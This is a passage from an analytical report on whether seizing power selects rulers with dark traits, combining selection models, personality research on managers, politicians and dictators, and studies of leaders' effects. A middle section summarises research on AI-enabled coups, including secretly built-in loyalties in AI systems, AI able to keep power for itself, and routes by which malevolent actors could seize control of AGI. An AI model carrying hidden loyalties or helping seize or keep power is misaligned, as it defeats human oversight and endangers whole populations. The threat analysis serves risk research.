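A different model treats the dark trait as continuous. Each person has two scores, one for the trait and one for whatever brings people to supreme power, including talent, ambition, position and luck. The model assumes that each score follows a bell curve and that together they form a bivariate normal distribution with correlation *r*. The one person in a million with the highest score for reaching power becomes a ruler.

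Those people score at least 4.75 standard deviations above the average on reaching power, and 4.95 above it on average. Their average on the dark trait is *r* times that. A correlation of 0.1 puts the typical ruler half a standard deviation above the public, and a correlation of 0.3 puts him one and a half above it. The share of rulers with an extreme score, more than two standard deviations above the mean, is then roughly the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

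(2 − 4.95*r*) / √(1 − *r*²)

In the general population, 2.3% of people score that high. The table shows the share among rulers, with less and more severe selection for comparison.

| Correlation | One in a thousand | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 29% | 44% |

A correlation of 0.1 means that the trait accounts for only 1% of the variation in who reaches power. This effect would go unnoticed among ordinary people, but it nearly triples the share of extreme scorers among people selected at a rate of one in a million. If the trait is a slight handicap, that share falls instead. The sign of even a very small correlation therefore matters a good deal, and studies of modest size often cannot establish it.

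The two models agree fairly well. The advantage of 15 in the odds calculation corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.3.

The weakest assumption is that the correlation holds in the extreme tail. Under a bivariate normal distribution, each step closer to supreme power brings the same average increase in the trait. Researchers measure such correlations in samples of a few hundred students, managers or candidates for parliament, which are too small to show whether the pattern holds for one person in a million. Narcissism might help at moderate levels and hurt at extreme ones, in which case the average ruler could be more narcissistic than the public while extreme narcissists remained rare. Luck could also matter far more than traits at the top, for example if power goes to the colonel whose regiment happens to guard the palace. But the correlation could equally be stronger near the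 top, since dark traits may make little difference to who becomes head of a department and a great deal to who survives a purge.

The same model can estimate how much selection for ruthlessness would also select for cruelty. Suppose that psychopathy correlates 0.3 with reaching power, and that sadism has no effect except through its correlation with psychopathy. If the two traits correlate at 0.24, the pooled figure from Quinapanta-Castro and colleagues, sadism would correlate only 0.3 × 0.24, or 0.07, with reaching power, and about 5% of rulers would be extreme sadists. If they correlate at about 0.95, as in the German student sample, the share would be about 27%. The estimate therefore varies about fivefold depending on how the two traits are measured, which bears on the premise that some rulers would want suffering for its own sake.

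### Agreement, election, inheritance and lot

Other ways of choosing a ruler remove or replace some of these stages. When states create a world authority by agreement, each can veto a candidate it fears, which should favour cautious and perhaps dull people over bold ones. Candidates don't have to kill anyone to gain power, and wanting the job too obviously may count against them.

Elections select for ambition, because candidates must want office enough to spend years pursuing it. A narcissist's charm also helps when most voters see him only briefly. But opponents and journalists have reason to expose what a candidate wants to hide, and a willingness to have people killed is of little use in an ordinary campaign, so elections probably select for narcissism more than for callousness. Repeated elections also give voters a chance to remove a leader, unless someone abolishes them.

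Inheritance selects only weakly for dark traits, because an heir need not want power. But heirs in a dynasty that began with a seizure are more likely to have these traits, which have both genetic and environmental causes, and the heirs get both from the founder. In some dynasties, heirs also fight one another for the throne. Under a law attributed to Mehmed II, an Ottoman sultan could have his brothers put to death, which restored much of the selection that inheritance normally avoids.

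Choosing rulers by lot does give a random sample, and it gets much safer when the sample is larger than one. If 2% of people have a dangerous trait, a single ruler picked by lot has a 2% chance of having it. A council of fifteen has a 26% chance of including at least one such person, but the chance that they form a majority is about one in seven billion. (This is another illustration, and it assumes that one malevolent member could not frighten or charm the other fourteen.)

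All these methods govern only how somebody enters office. A president or a king can still attempt the kind of gradual seizure Svolik describes, and from then on the ordinary filters apply to him and to whoever he appoints.

### Selecting a circle as well as a leader

Every seizure of a state so far has required a group, so a seizure also selects the people around the leader. Hayek thought the whole group would come from what he called the worst elements of society, and he gave three reasons. First, educated people's values differ more, so the largest group with closely similar values will be one with low moral and intellectual standards. Second, a would-be dictator enlarges this group with docile and gullible people, who will accept a ready-made creed if they hear it often and loudly enough. Third, he unites them through hatred of an enemy, because people agree on that more easily than on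 a plan.

Hayek's point about education has held up worst, since eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee conference had doctorates. His point about hatred of an enemy has held up better, and Althaus and his co-authors later identified such hatred as one of the three components of fanaticism. Hayek also argued that economic planning would push democracies towards dictatorship, but Britain nationalised much of its industry after 1945 and kept holding elections. That counts against his view of how totalitarian states come about, but it is little evidence about who gets promoted inside one.

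Hayek describes the leader's close assistants more harshly than the crowd. He wrote that they must be devoted to the leader personally and otherwise "completely unprincipled and literally capable of everything", because any principle of their own might one day conflict with an order. This fits the careerists of such regimes better than the believers, but believers make difficult subordinates for the reason Hayek gives. When Stalin made his pact with Hitler in 1939, communists abroad who had spent years fighting fascism had to change their position or leave the party. Repeated tests of this kind would replace people who believe in a cause with people who believe in the leader or in very little.

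The circle matters for a singleton because the next ruler will probably come from it. In the odds illustration, about 9% of those who tried to seize power had the dark trait. If ten conspirators each had that chance independently, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of them had the trait. That person would then compete for the succession, where such traits may be most useful. Khrushchev's succession to Stalin suggests that people with such traits would not always win.

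The ruler's inner circle is also the main restraint on him. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that politburos, councils and legislatures help dictatorships survive because regular meetings under agreed rules let the ruler and his allies monitor each other, which makes a break between them less likely. This works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. When power shifts far enough towards the ruler, he abandons the institutions.

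### When machines replace the helpers

Advanced AI could bring about that shift very quickly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that it could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state. Past plotters needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate. If AI systems can do that work, a plotter does not need those people's consent, and can send machines if a unit refuses to storm a parliament.

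Davidson and his co-authors identify three main dangers. Heads of institutions could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone with access to the training process could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect and might go unnoticed while other people use the systems in armies and ministries. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

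These changes would not affect every filter in the same direction. Recruitment weakens most as a filter. A reputation for treachery used to make it hard to attract followers, but a man whom no competent officer would follow could now make a serious attempt. A secret loyalty requires even less social skill, since it depends on technical access and an ability to keep quiet, a combination close to Machiavellianism without the charm. Once in power, he would have few or no human allies capable of overthrowing him. In Svolik's terms, the dictatorship would be established from its first day. The selection that normally continues afterwards would stop, and the winner would stay in power whether or not he was good at surviving rivals.

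On the other hand, a seizure would become easier for people without dark traits. A coup with little personal danger and no face-to-face violence may tempt people who would never have led troops to a palace, including those who think they are saving the world from somebody worse. The share of malevolent people among successful plotters might even fall.

A fall in the share of rulers with the trait would not by itself make the world safer. Suppose, for illustration, that people with the trait are only 3 times as likely to try to seize power, but 3 times as likely to succeed once they need no allies, and that the trait no longer affects whether they keep power. The combined multiplier in the odds calculation is then 9 instead of 15, and the share of rulers with the trait drops from 23% to about 16%. If easier methods also made successful seizures three times as common, there would be about twice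 as many rulers with the trait as before.

The plotter still has to trust machines that somebody else may have designed and whose loyalties he may not be able to check. A very suspicious person could find this as hard as trusting a general, and with some reason, since AI systems capable of taking over a country for him might also be capable of keeping it for themselves. Davidson has compared that possibility in detail with takeover by humans. The machines might also refuse to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems not to assist coups, which would restore some of the check that soldiers used to provide, unless the plotter is in charge of the training.

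Jim Buhler's *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (2023) describes how malevolent people who value harm, punishment or destruction for its own sake might get control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Such a person might build the AGI himself, in a laboratory that either competed honestly or obtained the decisive inputs from the leading laboratory. The laboratory could steal these inputs through spies, hackers or bribery, or get them from a criminal who had already broken in. This AGI would also have to avoid being overpowered at once by somebody else's.

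Alternatively, he could take control of the leading laboratory's system, either by attacking it from outside or by using authorised control he already has, as an employee with decisive authority or as a member of a political institution with coercive power over the laboratory.

Buhler also considers people whose wishes are nasty but not catastrophic by themselves. Trying to work out what these people would want on reflection could make their wishes worse, as could an error in giving the system its goals. Such a person might also attack a benevolent system by reversing its aims. That would be catastrophic only if the original aims included promoting welfare and gave more weight to larger amounts of it.

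Buhler attaches no probabilities to these routes, so we can't use his list to estimate the size of the risk, but it helps show what kind of person each route would favour. Theft and sabotage favour rule-breakers, much as an old-fashioned coup does. Honest competition doesn't require murder, but it rewards whatever makes people good at running technology companies, which may include some dark traits. On the authorised route, a seizure plays no part in selection until very late. Before then, the candidates are selected by whatever process promoted people inside the company or the government in the years before anyone knew how much the position would matter. There may be only a few dozen candidates, so averages such as 23% or 6.5% are a poor guide, and the outcome could depend on the character of one or two people who got their jobs for ordinary reasons.

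## What studies show about the personalities of leaders and dictators

Both illustrations of selection use invented inputs, either an advantage in the odds at each stage or a correlation between a dark trait and reaching power. Psychologists have measured such correlations many times, but nearly always in workplaces. The evidence is weaker for the people most relevant to this report. Many managers have answered long questionnaires, and some politicians have answered short ones, but our knowledge of dictators' personalities comes from other people's opinions of them.

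### Managers

Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined results from earlier studies in a meta-analysis of 92 samples to test whether people with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to become leaders and whether they lead well. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative correlation with being effective, and a moderate negative correlation with "transformational" leadership, in which leaders inspire their followers and help them develop. A statement from Iowa State University (2018), where Credé worked, said that headlines claiming one in five chief executives was a psychopath were overblown.

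Psychologists usually call a correlation of around 0.1 weak. In the bell-curve model, a correlation that small nearly tripled the share of extreme scorers among rulers. A weak correlation should therefore reassure shareholders more than people worried about extreme rulers. It is compatible with strong selection at the very top, though it cannot show that such selection happens.

Landay and colleagues also found small but consistent curves in the relation between psychopathic tendencies and every measure of leadership, so a straight line may overstate what happens at the extremes. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Landay and Harms suggest that leaders may do best with a moderate level of these tendencies, because very psychopathic leaders are reckless and nasty, while people with no such tendencies may lack the boldness to make hard decisions.

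The figures for men are a little more worrying than the average. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, and people rated them as slightly more effective. Women with these tendencies were about as likely as other women to become leaders, and people rated them as less effective. Nearly everyone who has seized control of a state was a man, so the figures for men are the relevant ones.

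In this research, psychopathic tendencies include boldness, meanness and poor self-control, and boldness may explain much of their link with leadership. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an internet survey of 3,388 people, managers scored higher on psychopathic traits than people without managerial jobs. People in dangerous occupations such as firefighting also scored higher, though fire brigades seem unlikely to select for callousness. Most of the associations were small.

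Prevalence figures can look much more alarming. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), the source of the prevalence estimates in the odds illustration, reports psychopathy in 12.9% of people recruited through organisations and 1.9% of people in community samples. The odds are nearly eight times as high in the organisational samples, about half the factor of 15 that the illustration assumed for supreme rulers.

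But the 12.9% comes from only three samples totalling 668 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. Only one of the samples consisted of managers and executives. Another came from an Australian advertising agency where 48% of the participants were low-level employees. In the third, of Australian purchasing and supply professionals, anybody with a standardised score of 65 or more counted as a psychopath. Such scales have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 7% of an ordinary population would score that high if scores followed a bell curve. Students had a rate of 8.1%, which selection for power cannot explain because most students have no power over anybody. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, tried six definitions on 682 people and got low rates with all of them.

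The most useful of the three samples consists of 203 American managers and executives. According to *What is malevolence?*, the psychopathic managers in it were poor at managing people and got bad reviews from their subordinates, but they communicated well, thought strategically and sometimes got high appraisals from their superiors.

Narcissists also have an advantage in becoming leaders. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that extraversion could explain this, since narcissists tend to be outgoing and dominant, and groups choose such people to lead them. Groups that choose extraverts will still end up with leaders who are, on average, more narcissistic than the people who chose them, even if nobody was looking for a narcissist.

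Grijalva and colleagues expected narcissists to lead badly, but found no overall relation between narcissism and effectiveness as rated by supervisors, colleagues and subordinates. Narcissists did rate themselves as better leaders. The relation was curved rather than absent, and moderately narcissistic people led best. This supports the earlier doubt about whether a trait that helps at moderate levels still helps at extreme ones, although the finding concerns how well people lead rather than whether they become leaders, which is what matters for selection.

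People also tend to like narcissists less as they get to know them. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, groups without an appointed leader met for discussions over several weeks. After the first meeting, the other members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining, but by the end they called them hostile and arrogant. This fits the suggestion that a short plot may end before a leader's charm wears off. But conspirators would presumably judge a leader more carefully than people in a discussion group judge each other, because a mistake could get them executed.

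The selection argument should apply most strongly to Machiavellians, who seem well suited to taking power in small steps. Dolan (2025), in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, reports on a meta-analysis by Marbut, Harms and Credé of 163 samples with 510,925 people. They found no consistent sign that Machiavellians were more or less likely than others to get leadership positions, or that bosses and coworkers saw them as better or worse leaders. A possible reason is that workplaces limit Machiavellians to tactics like taking credit for a rival's work, and don't let them have the rival arrested.

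Subordinates of Machiavellian leaders fared much worse. Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half of the variance in followers' ratings of their relationship with the leader, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, and for more than a quarter of the variance in abusive supervision. These figures may be too high, because the studies relied heavily on subjective ratings, and an unhappy employee is likely to call the boss both manipulative and abusive. Marbut told Dolan that colleagues and supervisors tend not to realise how vicious the worst cases are. People also tended to see long-serving Machiavellians as more ethical, possibly because such leaders had changed what people in their organisations considered normal, which a ruler who cannot be voted out would have decades to do.

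The conditions in these workplace studies are very different from those of a seizure of power. A superior usually appoints a manager, who has to obey the law and can be dismissed at short notice. The studies provide some evidence about who wants to lead and whom other people accept as a leader, but not about who does well when success requires killing people.

### Candidates and elected politicians

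Politicians have at least competed for public power, but they rarely take psychologists' personality tests. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, surveyed 1,632 candidates in German state elections with a six-question scale covering Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and spitefulness. The average score was 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, which they call moderate. Younger, more right-leaning and more ideologically extreme candidates reported darker personalities. High scorers were also less extraverted, which is at odds with workplace research that describes narcissists as charming.

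*What is malevolence?* reports that these candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students in another study. Age probably doesn't explain the gap, since younger candidates scored higher than older ones, but the wording of the questions might. Maier, Oschatz and colleagues explain in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Political Elites Aversive Personality Scale (PEAPS)* that they avoided very extreme statements so that the scale would suit politicians. More people will agree with a mild statement than with a shocking one, so the same person would probably score higher on a scale of mild statements. Nobody can say how much of the gap is real unless both groups answer the same questions.

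Candidates may also lie, since they were promised nothing for an honest answer and a leaked one could have ended a career. Scores stayed fairly stable when 106 candidates answered for both the Berlin election of 2021 and its re-run in 2023, but people can give the same false answer twice. In PsyPost's *Surprising link found between dark traits in politicians and positive campaigning*, Mona Dian, who worked on the German surveys, warns that participants may give socially desirable answers. Her warning matters for the finding she was discussing, that candidates who described themselves as more aversive also claimed to campaign more positively.

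Results from other countries are mixed. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) cites research in which Danish politicians scored higher than voters on Honesty-Humility, the trait whose low end some psychologists equate with D. A review of research on dark traits in politicians (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 231 local politicians in Britain took a Machiavellianism test. The more Machiavellian politicians said they did more politicking, but the people who appraised 178 of the 231 did not rate the more Machiavellian ones significantly lower.

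There is some evidence that voters reward psychopathic traits. In a study of candidates from many countries between 2016 and 2018, each extra point on experts' psychopathy ratings went with a vote share 6% higher. Machiavellianism had no significant effect, and narcissism helped some right-wing candidates. The direction of the link isn't clear, because boldness may attract votes, but experts may also judge likely winners more harshly.

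Biographers and other specialists rated the general personality traits of 42 American presidents, from George Washington to George W. Bush. In 2012, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues used these ratings to estimate two sides of psychopathy, fearless dominance and impulsive antisociality. Presidents high in fearless dominance were more persuasive, handled crises better and performed better overall. Impulsive antisociality was associated with almost no advantages, and presidents high in it were rated worse on character and were more likely to face impeachment resolutions. This is consistent with the idea that recklessness holds psychopathic people back, though all of these men had become president. A fearless president can also be kind, so the ratings show much less about callousness.

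These politicians are more relevant to our question than managers are, but most of the German candidates will never govern, and all of them needed a party's approval before voters saw them. Elections may well attract ambitious people without favouring those who would kill to gain office.

### Elected leaders with autocratic reputations

Nai and Toros made the most systematic comparison involving autocrats, using the judgements of more than 1,800 scholars on 157 politicians who had competed in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. They classed 14 of the politicians as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump. The scholars rated two statements for each dark trait, such as that the candidate tends to be callous or insensitive, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

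| Trait | 14 autocrats | 143 other politicians | 59 right-wing politicians among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

These gaps are larger than the paper makes them sound. Nai and Toros put the difference in psychopathy at 0.67 standard deviations, using a shortcut that works only when two groups are about the same size. Their groups had 14 and 143 members. The usual formula, applied to their own test statistic of 4.20, gives

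4.20 × √(1/14 + 1/143) ≈ 1.18

The gap between the autocrats and other right-wing politicians rises from 0.60 to about 0.75 in the same way.

The ratings may reflect the scholars' politics as well as the politicians' personalities. The scholars leaned somewhat to the left, with an average of 4.39 on a ten-point scale, and all the autocrats were right-wing. Comparing the autocrats only with other right-wing politicians removes some of this bias and cuts the psychopathy gap from 0.90 points to 0.50. Partisanship can affect such judgements. Smith and colleagues describe a series of American surveys in which strong Democrats gave Donald Trump an average of 6.50 for Machiavellianism and strong Republicans gave him 3.80. Those raters were ordinary voters, and scholars may be more careful.

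Reputation is a more serious problem than politics. Nai and Toros stress that they never asked the scholars who was an autocrat. They picked the 14 autocrats themselves, based on how political and media observers regularly described them. But the scholars had read the same news. If a leader jails journalists, observers will call him an autocrat and raters will call him callous, so the two labels would go together even if his personality were ordinary. Each politician also had an average of only about six raters. Their agreement with one another is only slightly reassuring, because people who share a source of information tend to agree.

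All 14 came to office through elections, and the data leave out countries without competitive elections, such as China and North Korea. Some were not autocrats for long. Serzh Sargsyan of Armenia resigned after six days in office when crowds protested against his staying on for what would have been a third term, and Austria's Heinz-Christian Strache resigned over a video in which he allegedly offered government contracts for favourable press coverage. The comparison is therefore of little use for understanding coups. It is more relevant to Caplan's fear of an elected world government that turns totalitarian, since several of the 14 have concentrated power while in office. However, most of them were already famous for doing so when they were rated.

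### Dictators rated from a distance

Dictators who took power by force almost never appear in this research. Of the 40 studies that Smith and colleagues found, 32 relied wholly or partly on outside raters and 20 dealt mainly with the United States. Fifteen drew on the same two collections of expert ratings, so there is less independent evidence than the number of studies suggests. The evidence is thinnest for sadism, the trait that matters most for the premise about suffering for its own sake. Only five of the 40 studies measured it. Two of these asked American voters about presidential candidates, and the other three, by Frederick Coolidge, Daniel Segal and colleagues, examined Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il.

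Coolidge and Segal asked raters to complete a personality disorder questionnaire about a dictator. Some raters were academics and others had direct experience of him. Scores on the questionnaire have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Dictator | Sadistic | Narcissistic |
|---|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Saddam Hussein | 81.0 | 74.2 |
| Kim Jong-il | 81.1 | 76.0 |

All six scores are at least 2.4 standard deviations above average. If scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one person in a hundred would reach that level.

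One objection to these ratings is that the raters knew what these men had done. Anybody who knows that Saddam Hussein's police tortured prisoners will probably agree that he was cruel. But a record of cruelty rarely reveals the motive behind it, and an outsider's answers to a questionnaire can hardly establish that motive. The profiles are also suspiciously alike, perhaps because tyrants resemble one another or perhaps because the raters shared an idea of what a tyrant is like. Wartime profiles have a further bias because they describe an enemy. In 1943, when the United States was at war with Germany, the American intelligence service that preceded the CIA called Hitler a "neurotic psychopath", among other things.

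The three dictators came to power in different ways. Hitler became chancellor legally and then dismantled the constitution. Saddam Hussein rose in a party that had taken over Iraq in a coup, and pushed aside its president eleven years later. Kim Jong-il inherited North Korea from his father. Kim scored highest of the three, the opposite of what we would expect if seizing power selected for sadism and inheriting it did not. But a single heir can't settle the question, particularly since Kim had spent years working for his father's police state.

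A 2004 study by Mark Haviland and colleagues covered more leaders and got less dramatic results. They compared existing personality descriptions of 42 national leaders with an expert profile of a psychopath. The 13 leaders they classed as controversial averaged 0.21, and the 29 they classed as respected averaged −0.14. Such scores are normally correlations, so even the controversial leaders matched the profile only loosely. Here too, reputation influenced the grouping and probably the descriptions.

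Researchers also choose which autocrats to study, and they choose the notorious ones. No expert panel has rated the sadism of Amadou Toumani Touré, who overthrew Mali's dictator in 1991 and handed power to an elected president the following year, or of the Portuguese officers who ended their country's dictatorship in 1974 while firing hardly a shot.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 300 people seize power and 60 of them, or 20%, have a strong dark trait. Half of those 60 commit atrocities, and so do a tenth of the other 240. That makes 30 rulers with the trait who commit atrocities and 24 without it. A psychologist who studied only these 54 rulers would find the trait in 56% of them, nearly three times its share among everyone who seized power.

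### People who knew Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Biographies contain much more detail than rating scales, and some of it was recorded before the subject's worst crimes. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note that called Stalin too rude and proposed removing him as general secretary of the party. The note is valuable evidence because Lenin knew Stalin well and could not have been influenced by the terror of the 1930s. But Lenin had ordered public hangings himself and was not complaining that Stalin was too violent. Rudeness to comrades is at most a weak sign of malevolence.

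The documents on Stalin's later rule leave no doubt that he was ruthless. In 1937 and 1938 he and a few colleagues approved lists with about 40,000 names, most of them for execution. It is much less certain whether he enjoyed the killing. In one famous story, he laughs helplessly while a bodyguard acts out how Grigory Zinoviev, an old comrade, begged for his life in his last moments. The story comes from Alexander Orlov, a secret police officer who defected. Orlov was in Spain at the time, so he can only have heard it from somebody else.

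Hitler's record is also hard to interpret. According to *What is malevolence?*, he was a vegetarian for moral reasons and described the slaughter of animals in gruesome detail at dinner to put his companions off their meat. This could reflect pity for animals or some pleasure in disgusting his companions. Historians have found no evidence that he ever visited a death camp, which may fit a fanatic who wanted the Jews dead better than a sadist who needed to see his victims.

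The most damaging testimony about Mao comes from his doctor, Li Zhisui, who published a memoir in 1994 after moving to the United States. Li recalled a circus where a child acrobat fell and was badly hurt. The audience was horrified, but Mao went on talking and laughing. Former members of Mao's staff disputed the memoir, and Li wrote it long after the famine and the Cultural Revolution had settled Mao's reputation abroad. If the story is true, Mao was callous in that he didn't notice or didn't care that the child was hurt, but nothing in it suggests that the injury pleased him.

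Althaus and Baumann judge that all three men had strongly elevated dark traits. This seems well supported for callousness and reasonably well supported for narcissism, since all three encouraged, or at least accepted, enormous personality cults. The evidence for sadism is weaker, and much of it consists of anecdotes that their enemies had reason to repeat.

### Revolutionaries and the missing comparison

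Colgan's work on revolutionary leaders comes closest to testing whether seizing power selects for certain kinds of leader. In a 2013 article, he argued that revolutions favour a particular kind of leader and that this helps explain why revolutionary states get into so many international conflicts. He had many more cases than Coolidge and Segal, but he studied conflict between states and did not test anyone's personality.

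A government can be warlike for other reasons. Neighbours may attack a revolutionary state because they fear that the revolution will spread. Revolutions also often produce personalist dictatorships, in which no institution is strong enough to restrain or punish the leader. A fairly ordinary person might behave aggressively in that position. Nor is any of the qualities Colgan names (ambition, ruthlessness and risk tolerance) a dark trait by itself. George Washington, for example, led an armed revolution and then gave up power twice.

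*Why Leaders Fight* is a book about how leaders' lives before office affect their readiness to use force. It uses what its publisher calls the largest set of data on leaders' backgrounds ever gathered, covering military service, family and occupation, and treats risk tolerance as a product of such experiences. This makes the book useful for predicting wars, but career records don't show whether a leader cares about other people's pain.

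Nobody seems to have compared coup leaders, revolutionaries, heirs and elected rulers on dark traits. None of the 40 studies that Smith and colleagues collected does so, but they searched only English-language work since 2002 and left out book chapters, so they may have missed one. The premise that seizures of power select for dark traits rests on reasoning, weak correlations among managers, and ratings of elected leaders and a few notorious dictators.

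There have been enough rulers for a study to compare those who seized power with those who were elected. Suppose, for illustration, that 23% of rulers who seized power had a strong dark trait, as in the odds model, and that 6% of elected rulers did. A study with about 66 rulers of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and the world has had several hundred dictators since 1945.

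Getting fair ratings would be much harder, because raters would have to judge each ruler from records made before he took power, without knowing who he was or what he did later. Stalin has plenty of such records, since he had a long career in the party first. Far fewer exist for someone like Samuel Doe, an army master sergeant whom few Liberians had heard of until he and a small group of soldiers killed the president in April 1980.

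## Whether rulers' characters or their regimes explain atrocities

People who seize power may well have darker traits than the people they rule, but this matters for a singleton only if a ruler's character changes what the regime does. The history of atrocities can't easily settle the question, because the same conditions tend to produce both cruel rulers and mass killing. Althaus and Baumann accept that political instability and weak rule of law favour people who are willing to murder and betray. A collapsing country might therefore get both a ruler like Stalin and mass killing, even if the ruler's character added little to the killing. To measure what rulers add, researchers need cases in which one ruler replaced another for reasons unrelated to the state of the country.

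### Rulers who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, studied the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and identified 57 who died in office from natural causes, such as heart attacks, or from accidents. They left out assassinations because the state of the country may prompt them. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, skipping the year of the death.

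They did not test whether growth rose or fell, since losing a good leader should lower it and losing a bad one should raise it. They tested whether it changed by more than it normally does in that country. Their statistic, *J*, is an average over all the deaths:

J = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ² / T)

Here σ² is the variance of the country's yearly growth and *T* is five years. The bottom of the fraction is the squared change expected from chance alone, so *J* should be about 1 if leaders make no difference.

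| Leaders who died | Deaths | J | Probability of so large a J by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 5.7% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 1.9% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% |

For autocrats, Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points to annual economic growth. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference. Six of the 57 leaders fall in neither group. When Jones and Olken reran the analysis as if every leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused it.

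Restraints seem to matter within dictatorships too. The effect was strong for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties and undetectable for the fifteen who ruled with them. It was also stronger where there was no legislature. Autocrats who had seized power seemed to matter somewhat more than those who had gained it in other ways, though the two statistical tests differ on how much, and there were only thirteen autocrats in each group. Seizures of power may produce more extreme rulers, for better or worse, or people who seize power may just leave fewer restraints in place.

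This evidence concerns growth, and a ruler can be bad for growth without being cruel. Samora Machel nationalised all private land in Mozambique, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year until he died in a plane crash in 1986. Bad policy and a guerrilla war can explain that decline even if Machel had no dark traits. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in armed conflict after leaders died and found nothing unusual. They warn that, because wars are rare, a sample this small could miss an effect. The conflict data cover only fighting between armed sides, so they would not capture a purge or a deliberate famine.

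These results also reveal little about individual rulers. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual national leaders contributed to growth and found that few of the contributions were statistically significant, probably because growth is noisy. Yearly growth in Jones and Olken's countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so a five-year average can be off by about 6 / √5, or 2.7 points, by chance alone. That is more than the typical leader's effect. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that dictators matter without knowing which ones did. Millions of deaths are much easier to distinguish from normal variation than a point or two of growth, but there are far fewer such cases to compare.

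### Monarchs who inherited their power

Assigning rulers at random would be a better test, and Europe's hereditary monarchies came surprisingly close to doing so. Crowns passed by birth whatever the heir's abilities, and generations of marriage between relatives, which nobody at the time knew to be so harmful, left some heirs much less able than others. Carlos II of Spain was as inbred as a child of two siblings. About half of his inbreeding came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest came from earlier marriages between relatives.

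Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, used this accident to study 339 monarchs in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. They measured ability using the grades that Frederick Adams Woods, a historian, gave to royal intellects in the early twentieth century. Woods may have thought kings clever because their countries did well, so Ottinger and Voigtländer relied on the part of ability that inbreeding predicted. Woods believed that marriage within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so this bias would have worked against their result. A monarch one standard deviation more able than average enlarged the state's territory by about 16% and its urban population by about 14%.

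Here too, the effect depended on how limited the ruler's power was. Ottinger and Voigtländer measured the limits on each monarch's authority five to ten years before the reign began, so the monarch could not have created them. When limits were weak, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability raised territory by about 14% and urban population by about 16%. When limits were strong, the effect was slightly negative but not statistically significant. In England, a monarch's ability mattered before 1600 but not afterwards, as Parliament grew stronger.

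Both studies therefore support a qualified version of the premise, that a ruler's personal qualities affect his country when nobody can stop him. A singleton founded by force would be an extreme case of such unchecked rule. But Ottinger and Voigtländer measured intelligence, not kindness. Abler monarchs fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles, while emotional stability and similar traits explained much less of the effect. Intelligence would presumably also make a sadistic ruler better at getting what he wanted.

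The evidence on character itself is thin. Althaus and Baumann cite a 2014 study by Gallagher and Allen in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Jones and Olken's results suggest that personality should matter least in leaders of this kind, but presidents have the most freedom in foreign policy. A 2020 study of European royalty by Dube and Harish, which Ottinger and Voigtländer discuss, found more conflict under queens than under kings. Men score higher on dark traits on average, so this finding counts against the view that callous rulers are the main cause of wars, though neighbours may have attacked queens because they expected them to be weak.

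Besley and Reynal-Querol found in 2017 that, where constraints on rulers were weak, economies grew faster under hereditary rulers than under others. They argue that hereditary rulers plan further ahead, since a king who expects his son to inherit has reason to invest. The finding would also fit the idea that people who fight their way to power rule worse than people born to it, but nobody has separated the two explanations.

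### Stalin and Khrushchev

Khrushchev led the same party as Stalin, with the same doctrine, but killed far fewer people, and Gorbachev did less harm still. Althaus and Baumann cite both men to argue that leaders who share an ideology can still act very differently because of their personalities.

The comparison shows that Marxism-Leninism did not require killing on Stalin's scale, but it is weaker evidence that character made the difference. Khrushchev himself had approved arrests and executions in the late 1930s, as party chief in Moscow and then Ukraine. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former police chief and one of the most feared men in the country, proposed the first large release of prisoners, more than a million people, in the spring of 1953. Stalin had just died, and several men were competing for power and needed supporters.

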